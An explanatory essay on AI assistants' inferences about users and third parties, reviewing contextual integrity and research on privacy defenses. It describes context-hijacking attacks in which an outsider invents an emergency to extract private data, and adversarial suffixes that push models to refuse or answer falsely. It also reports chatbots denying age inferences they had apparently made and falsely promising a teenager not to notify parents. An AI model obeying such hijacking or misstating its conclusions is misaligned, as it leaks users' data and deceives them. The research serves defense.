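On the access view, a blackmailer and the friend worried about abuse cause the same loss of privacy if they learn the same fact. The view is useful for working out what each recipient would learn from a reply, but it offers no reason to help the friend and refuse the blackmailer, and it doesn't protect the engineer whose employer wrongly expects her to resign. Source control explains why the man with the recipes should have a say over his profile, but it gives too much weight to the wishes of the abusive boyfriend and the secretive politician. Contextual integrity can explain all these cases because its judgments depend on who receives a conclusion and for what purpose.

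It also covers what happens to information after a company collects it. *Beyond Disclosure* argues that an assessment of harm must include whether anyone later inferred something from the information or used it outside its original context.

The theory needs two additions to be workable. The first is that users should decide what an assistant may conclude about them. Norms for AI assistants are unsettled, but the assistant can ask the user instead of guessing what people in general would accept. Asking also makes sense because people disagree about what violates their privacy, which *Say Something Else* (2026) attributes to differences in their experiences and preferences.

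An assistant usually can't ask third parties, so it should apply a threshold of harm instead. It should not give anyone a sensitive conclusion about an identifiable third party if exposure could seriously harm that person, unless silence would risk comparable harm. This rule protects a gay man in a homophobic town whatever his neighbours' norms are, and it lets the assistant help the woman whose friend may be in danger.

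### The case against it

Contextual integrity needs a setting with recognisable norms, and an assistant may not have one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents can work in many contexts at once and turn a single instruction into actions across several services. They also help shape the settings whose norms are supposed to govern them. Some researchers conclude that the theory must be abandoned because agents do not yet have a space with well-defined norms. Others think its central intuition is sound but that developers must apply it differently.

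Developers can also pick norms that suit them, and the people an assistant discusses can't predict what it will decide. A short list of forbidden conclusions would be cruder, but anyone could read it and check whether the assistant followed it.

Contextual integrity is still needed after the two additions, which let users decide about themselves and protect everyone else through a threshold of harm. Many conclusions about third parties are too mild to reach that threshold. Suppose a user asks the assistant to estimate a colleague's salary from his car, his house and his holidays. The colleague is unlikely to suffer serious harm, yet most people would consider this prying. If the user is preparing to ask for a raise, the usual pay for the job would be just as useful. The threshold also doesn't settle who should receive a conclusion when silence is dangerous. The norms of friendship and work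 are needed to explain why the assistant may discuss the warning signs of abuse with a friend but not with the victim's employer.

The objection about predictability is more successful. A fixed rule is better than judgement where exposure is especially dangerous and users can easily invent a good motive. For example, an assistant should never guess a named private individual's sexual orientation for someone else, or locate a stranger's home from a photograph. Contextual integrity can justify these rules, but the assistant shouldn't reconsider them in every conversation.

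### An ordered procedure

An assistant could apply these conclusions by asking five questions in order:

1. Who is the subject? If it is the user, follow the user's wishes. If it is a third party, apply the fixed rules and the threshold of harm. If this is unclear, consider which mistake would be worse.
2. Does the task need the inference? If it doesn't, the assistant should not pursue the conclusion or save it.
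3. Who will receive the conclusion, including anyone who could work it out from the reply or from what the assistant does?
4. How sure is the conclusion, given how common the condition is?
5. What would an error cost, and who would pay? This includes the cost of missing something true.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses similar questions to create test cases for assistants. The questions are whether the subject is the user or a third party, whether the recipient has authority to receive the information, and whether the amount shared is proportional to the need. In one kind of test case, the third party has not agreed to any sharing, so two doctors may discuss general lessons from their work but not details about particular patients.

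*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a check that an assistant runs before it acts. The assistant labels each planned flow of information with details such as its recipient and type, simulates what the recipient could deduce, compares the flow with the norms and reaches a verdict. The assistant has no list of who may know each fact, so it has to infer that too, which is an awkward feature of any such procedure. For example, to avoid revealing a woman's pregnancy to colleagues who don't know about it, an assistant may have to work out which of them she has already told.

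The answers to the five questions point to one of five responses. The assistant can use a conclusion silently if it concerns the user, helps with the request, is not revealed to anyone else and would do little damage if wrong, as with the low-salt recipes. It should state the conclusion if the user has asked for it or needs it to make a decision. If the conclusion is uncertain and an error would do serious harm, it should ask. For example, if a user mentions a missed period and wants to take isotretinoin, the assistant should ask about pregnancy as well as give the warning.

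An assistant can also answer less precisely. *Say Something Else* distinguishes suppressing information from generalising it, and argues that an assistant should work out how much information is enough for the purpose. The employer gets an estimate for the whole group, and the user preparing for a pay negotiation gets the usual range for the job. Declining is appropriate when even a vague answer would expose someone, as with the colleague who may be pregnant.

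### Over-refusal and paternalism

The procedure lets an assistant help a daughter who asks whether her father's forgetfulness could be dementia, which a ban on questions about other people's health would prevent. She is a proper recipient if she looks after him, the assistant can present dementia as one possibility among several, and missing it could leave him without treatment. Fictional characters and medieval kings don't need this protection. The assistant should also explain why people in general stop drinking, although some users will apply the answer to a colleague. Refusing would deprive everyone else of ordinary knowledge and protect the colleague very little.

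The procedure can't detect every lie. A user who wants to pry into his sister's health may claim to be looking after her. The assistant can limit the damage by giving advice that is mainly useful to someone who wants to help, such as how to suggest that she see a doctor, instead of deducing what is wrong with her.

Paternalism is more likely when the inference is about the user, as when an assistant steers Alice away from demanding jobs because it thinks she is ill. An assistant that uses an inference without mentioning it should not remove options the user would want to consider. The man with the recipes can add salt at the table, but Alice can't apply for jobs she never saw. The assistant should show her the full range of jobs and ask whether she wants to take her health into account.

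Children and people in immediate danger are exceptions, because some protections would be useless if the people they protect could decline them. But the protection should be no greater than the evidence supports. If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, removing some features is tolerable because she can get them back, but telling her parents about her conversations would not be.

### Honesty about withheld conclusions

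Someone who guesses at dinner that a friend is pregnant can keep quiet without deceiving anyone, and an assistant may do the same. But it must not deny having reached a conclusion or claim that it couldn't reach one.

Chatbots don't always observe this distinction. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes tests of five popular chatbots in which researchers posed as users of different ages. When the supposed children gave only indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon, the chatbots recognised them as under 13 in 19% of cases after one clue and 42% after six. In one reply, Gemini claimed it was "unable to guess your age" because it had no personal information about the user. In another conversation, ChatGPT worked out from a date of birth that the user was five, then gave the age as 16 in its next answer.

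The researchers suspect "willful ignorance" because some chatbots insisted that a user was not a child while writing to that user in childish language. The chatbots also estimated the ages of apparent teenagers and adults more readily than those of apparent children. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the chatbots were hiding their conclusions, because a chatbot might copy a user's emojis and misspellings without having estimated the user's age.

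A false assurance about what will happen to a conclusion about the user is worse than no assurance. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account had parental notifications turned on. A teenager might reveal much more because of that promise.

If a user asks what the assistant has concluded about them, it should answer truthfully, after a warning if the answer may be upsetting. If the user asks whether a colleague is pregnant, the assistant can reply that it doesn't guess that about particular people. It should give the same reply whether the signs are strong or weak, so that the refusal reveals nothing. If the user then asks whether it has privately reached a view, it should decline to answer, whether or not it has. "I can't tell" would often be false, but "I don't guess about that" can be true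 even when nobody knows whether the model's internal activity amounts to a conclusion, because it describes what the assistant does.

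## Methods for building restraint into an assistant

Telling a model to be discreet does not reliably make it follow a privacy procedure. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a summary of the CIMemories tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues. In those tests, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. Developers have therefore looked for ways to restrict what a model sees, train its judgement, adjust its answers as it writes them, or check its drafts.

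### Limiting what the model sees

Paula's assistant could not have hinted at her diabetes to a conference hotel if it had not had access to the three notes that reveal it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on this principle from two language models. The first receives the user's task and all her stored data, and selects the data the task needs. The second receives only that selection and talks to the outside party. Nothing the outside party writes reaches the first model.

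This separation protects against what the researchers call context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify sharing private information. In one example, someone taking a restaurant booking claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age, and the model treats this as a small concession. An ordinary assistant built on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of private information when outsiders simply asked for it, but only 45% under attack. With the filter, it withheld 97% in both cases, but the share of information it supplied when tasks called for it fell from 99% to 89%. The assistant can ask the user when an outsider seems to need something the filter held back, as when a doctor's office asks about exercise.

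The filter depends on a clear description of the task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as scheduling or recommendations, the share of private information withheld fell from 97% to 69%. The data it lets through can also reveal what it removed, since an email address may contain the user's name and suggest their gender. The test profiles were tidier than real memories, with 26 labelled fields such as "allergies", whereas one of Paula's revealing notes is a tax record. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering as a remedy for leaks like hers, but have not tested it.

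Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a newer method, PrivacyChecker, which lets the model see all the data. Before acting, the model lists the information flows, describes each by the five parameters of contextual integrity, and marks it as allowed or withheld. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark that checks whether an assistant's final action reveals something sensitive, this reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33% to 8%. In live tests with OpenAI's o3, leakage fell from 24% to 7% when the task involved two software tools, but only from 29% to 17% when it involved three. PrivacyChecker also lacks AirGapAgent's separation, so an outsider could present an invented emergency to the same model that judges what to share.

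### Training a model's judgement

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the model itself. They first instructed models to consider each personal detail before answering and decide whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. GPT-4 invented about 700 tasks for this purpose, each mixing details that the task required with details that the assistant should withhold. The score for an answer was

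R = (required keywords included ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords included ÷ all restricted keywords)

or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. Suppose a hotel booking requires Paula's name, arrival date and departure date, and the restricted keywords are her salary and her diagnosis. A draft that includes all three required details and the diagnosis scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A draft that omits the departure date but reveals nothing restricted scores 2/3. An empty reply scores 0, so the model can't do well just by keeping quiet. For each task, the training compares several drafts and makes the model more likely to write ones that score above their average.

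The researchers then tested the models on PrivacyLens, where another model rated helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leakage, original (%) | Leakage, told to reason (%) | Leakage, trained (%) | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, told to reason | Helpfulness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
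| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, training reduced leakage by about a third for three of the models without making them much less helpful. Llama leaked little before training, partly because it was so unhelpful. Among its helpful answers, leakage fell from 39% to 29%.

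The scoring rule only looks for particular words, which is a serious weakness. If the restricted keyword is "diabetes", a draft that asks for somewhere to store insulin loses no points. The training therefore discourages a model from stating a secret but not from hinting at it, and InferPriv found that leading models already hint at secrets far more often than they state them. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements instead. According to *PiSAs* (2026), people labelled scenarios for what a reply leaked, what it left out and which reply they preferred, and the researchers built the training rewards from those labels. Human judges could penalise the insulin request if they notice what it implies.

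### Adjusting the precision of an answer

When someone asks where a photograph was taken, the right answer may be a city rather than an address or a refusal. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) control how precisely a model answers by altering its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes the picture and the question.

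One method uses the model's hidden state just before it begins its answer to decide how precisely to locate a photograph. The VLM-GeoPrivacy benchmark has three levels: withhold the location, name the country or city, or give the exact place. When the hidden states for 717 photographs from the benchmark were averaged by level, the averages fell in order along a common direction. For a new photograph, the software measures how far the hidden state lies in that direction and uses two cutoffs to choose a level.

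The software then steers the answer towards that level. The researchers had calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states in answers that withhold a location and in answers that name a city. If a photograph calls for restraint, the software adds a multiple of that difference to the hidden state for each word or part of a word the model produces. It makes the opposite adjustment if an exact answer is appropriate, and no adjustment if the country or city is enough. The table shows the results before and after steering.

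| Model | Matched the annotators (%) | Too detailed (%) | Not detailed enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.9 → 54.1 | 23.0 → 16.9 | 37.0 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 47.3 → 58.5 | 43.6 → 30.7 | 9.1 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38.7 → 54.3 | 40.7 → 28.0 | 20.6 → 17.7 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0 → 54.1 | 26.2 → 18.8 | 40.8 → 27.1 |

Steering reduced both kinds of error for three of the four models, whereas adding a privacy policy to the prompt made answers less detailed even where detail was appropriate. Steering lowered general ability scores by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the software chose the wrong level of detail for 35% to 44% of the photographs. Even when the researchers supplied the right level, the final answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time.

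The method did worse on a second collection, DoxBench, even after the researchers recalculated the steering directions for it. Steering raised the share of matching answers from 14–35% to 30–44%. A system that always withheld the location would have matched about 64%, because that was the correct response to 65 of the 101 test photographs.

The hidden states predicted the right level better than the models' own answers did. This might be because the models encode what to withhold but fail to use that information when they answer. It could also be because the states encode whether a picture shows a living room or a monument, which would predict the annotators' labels without any judgement about privacy. Neither the method nor the benchmark's labels depend on who is asking.

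### Guessing the secret from a draft

A developer can also check a message after the model has written it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for people who want to anonymise their online comments. One model guesses personal attributes from a text and explains which clues it used, and a second model rewrites the passages containing them. The first model then guesses again from the new version alone. The process repeats until the first model fails to guess the attributes or the two reach a set number of rounds.

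GPT-4 correctly guessed 87% of the attributes in comments from 426 Reddit profiles. A commercial tool that blanks out names, places and similar details reduced this to 66%. The guess-and-rewrite loop reduced it to 45% after three rounds and 42% after five. When the rewriter worked without the guesses, GPT-4 got about ten percentage points more right. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

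Huang and colleagues suggest using a similar loop on an assistant's drafts, but haven't tried it. Suppose Paula's assistant drafts a reply to the conference coordinator that mentions her meeting on Friday and makes some requests of the hotel. The loop might go like this:

| Round | Requests in the draft | First guess | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetarian breakfasts with carbohydrate counts, and a refrigerator for insulin | Type 1 diabetes, because of the insulin | "Insulin" becomes "medication" |
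| 2 | Vegetarian breakfasts with carbohydrate counts, and a refrigerator for medication | Diabetes, because of the carbohydrate counts and the medication that must stay cold | Remove the counts and the reason for the refrigerator |
| 3 | Vegetarian breakfasts and a refrigerator | Vegetarian | None, so the assistant sends it |

The rewriter has to keep the Friday meeting and the vegetarian breakfasts because the coordinator needs to know about them. Paula still gets somewhere to keep her insulin, but she loses the carbohydrate counts, which she might have wanted more than secrecy. Huang and colleagues recommend that an assistant explain the risk and get the user's approval whenever a reply could still reveal something sensitive.

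The loop protects Paula only against recipients who guess no better than the guesser and know no more about her. Sometimes the subject of a message is itself the clue. After a rewriter removed every reference to the author's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, the model still guessed the author's sex correctly.

Wrong guesses matter too. If a Muslim user's assistant asks for a non-alcoholic drink, the guesser might wrongly infer that she is pregnant, and so might her colleagues. A loop that checks only whether the guesser identified her religion would still approve the message.

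### What the people concerned can do

AirGapAgent lets users instruct its filter in ordinary language, for example to share only their name and as little else as possible. A user could restrict inferred facts the same way, such as by telling the filter never to use health notes in job applications. Users can also see and correct stored conclusions, as in ChatGPT's memory summary, but the model may reach the same conclusions again.

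People can also change what they write before anyone runs a model on it. Wang and colleagues found that most people do this badly by hand, so *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers software called TRACE-RPS. TRACE refines the guess-and-rewrite loop by also measuring which words receive the most attention from the model when it guesses. RPS leaves the text as it is and adds a short string of characters to the end. It tries random changes to the string and keeps those that make a model more likely to begin its answer with "I" followed by "cannot" or "apologize". A model asked to profile the author should then refuse.

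In tests on invented comments, TRACE and RPS together reduced the accuracy of four open models from 50–57% to under 3%. An attacker who guessed at random whenever a model refused would still be right about 13–14% of the time. RPS requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so only TRACE could be used against closed models. It reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27%, while Staab and colleagues' loop reduced it to 26%.

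One model, Qwen2.5, gave its guesses even after saying that it couldn't. For models like this, the researchers designed strings that lead to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. The false answer hides the truth, but it could also harm her. Anyone who notices the extra string can delete it.

If a user asks the assistant why a colleague has stopped drinking, none of these tools helps the colleague. She has no account where she could see or correct the assistant's conclusion. TRACE-RPS can change only text she wrote herself, and here the user wrote the description of her. To show her the conclusion, the company would have to recognise her in other people's conversations and reveal what they had said about her.

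When a user asks about a woman who may be pregnant, the developer has to protect her privacy. An input filter is little use, because the user types the revealing facts into the conversation. The guess-and-rewrite loop might help if the guesser read the user's question first on its own and then with the draft answer. If the guesser became more confident that she was pregnant, the answer would have revealed something. None of these studies tried this.

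### Whose norms the methods enforce

Several of these methods are presented as applications of contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models applies the theory inadequately. Of the nine projects they reviewed, most specified the theory's five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. None judged flows by actual social norms or assessed whether those norms were legitimate.

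AirGapAgent, one of the nine, counts as private whatever a task doesn't need, which is data minimisation rather than contextual integrity. For example, telling a restaurant that a dinner is for someone's birthday may be unnecessary, but no norm forbids it. Gemini also supplied AirGapAgent's labels, one of which marked the user's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter.

PrivacyLens is also one of the nine, so the criticism affects the leakage figures for PrivacyChecker and for Lan and colleagues' training. Although that training came later, the same objection applies to it because GPT-4 decided which details were appropriate to share. The objection also applies to Chen and colleagues' steering, which relies on guidelines that researchers wrote. It does not apply to the loop or TRACE-RPS, because they only try to hide a list of attributes.

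Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject laws and surveys as substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Surveys record preferences, which can conflict with norms, as when patients would rather keep a contagious disease secret.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are right that a leakage rate of 8% means only that an assistant went against somebody's labels 8% of the time. But this is an objection to the labels more than to the methods, since a filter or a scoring rule could enforce better norms just as easily. An assistant can't assess the legitimacy of a norm every time it writes an email, so the developer has to do that when it sets the rules. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say the earlier work is still useful and mainly ask researchers to be careful about what they claim.

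Their practical criticism is harder to answer. A model's judgment of whether a flow of information is appropriate can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. Both AirGapAgent's filter and PrivacyChecker depend on such judgments.

### Conclusions that can't be undone and refusals that reveal

Once the coordinator has worked out that Paula has diabetes, no later correction can make him forget it. These methods also don't stop the system itself from inferring it. The filter reads all of Paula's notes to decide which to hide, and the guesser has to identify her illness before the rewriter can remove the clues. A developer can discard the guess and keep it from the rest of the system, but logging every guess would create the health profile that the check was supposed to keep from others.

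A refusal can also reveal the answer. Suppose a user thinks a colleague has a 30% chance of being pregnant. The assistant refuses to guess only when the signs of pregnancy are strong, which happens for 90% of colleagues who are pregnant and 10% of those who aren't. By Bayes's rule, a refusal multiplies the odds by nine, from 30/70 to 270/70, and raises the probability to 79%. If the assistant refuses all such questions, the probability stays at 30%.

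The decision to refuse should therefore depend on the question and not on the evidence about the answer. AirGapAgent comes close to this because its filter checks whether the task needs each type of information. An assistant booking a table can refuse to list the user's medications whether or not she takes any. The design could lose this advantage if the assistant checked with the user only when there was something to hide, since "I'll have to ask her" would then suggest that there was.

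Under this rule, an assistant can still name a photographed monument and decline to locate a photographed kitchen. The refusal reveals only that the kitchen looks private, which anyone can see from the picture. The rule fails when the right answer must depend on the evidence. A woman who asks whether a friend's messages suggest abuse needs a warning if the signs are strong, so she will learn something from not getting one. Giving everyone the same reply would protect the friend's privacy but might leave the woman in danger.
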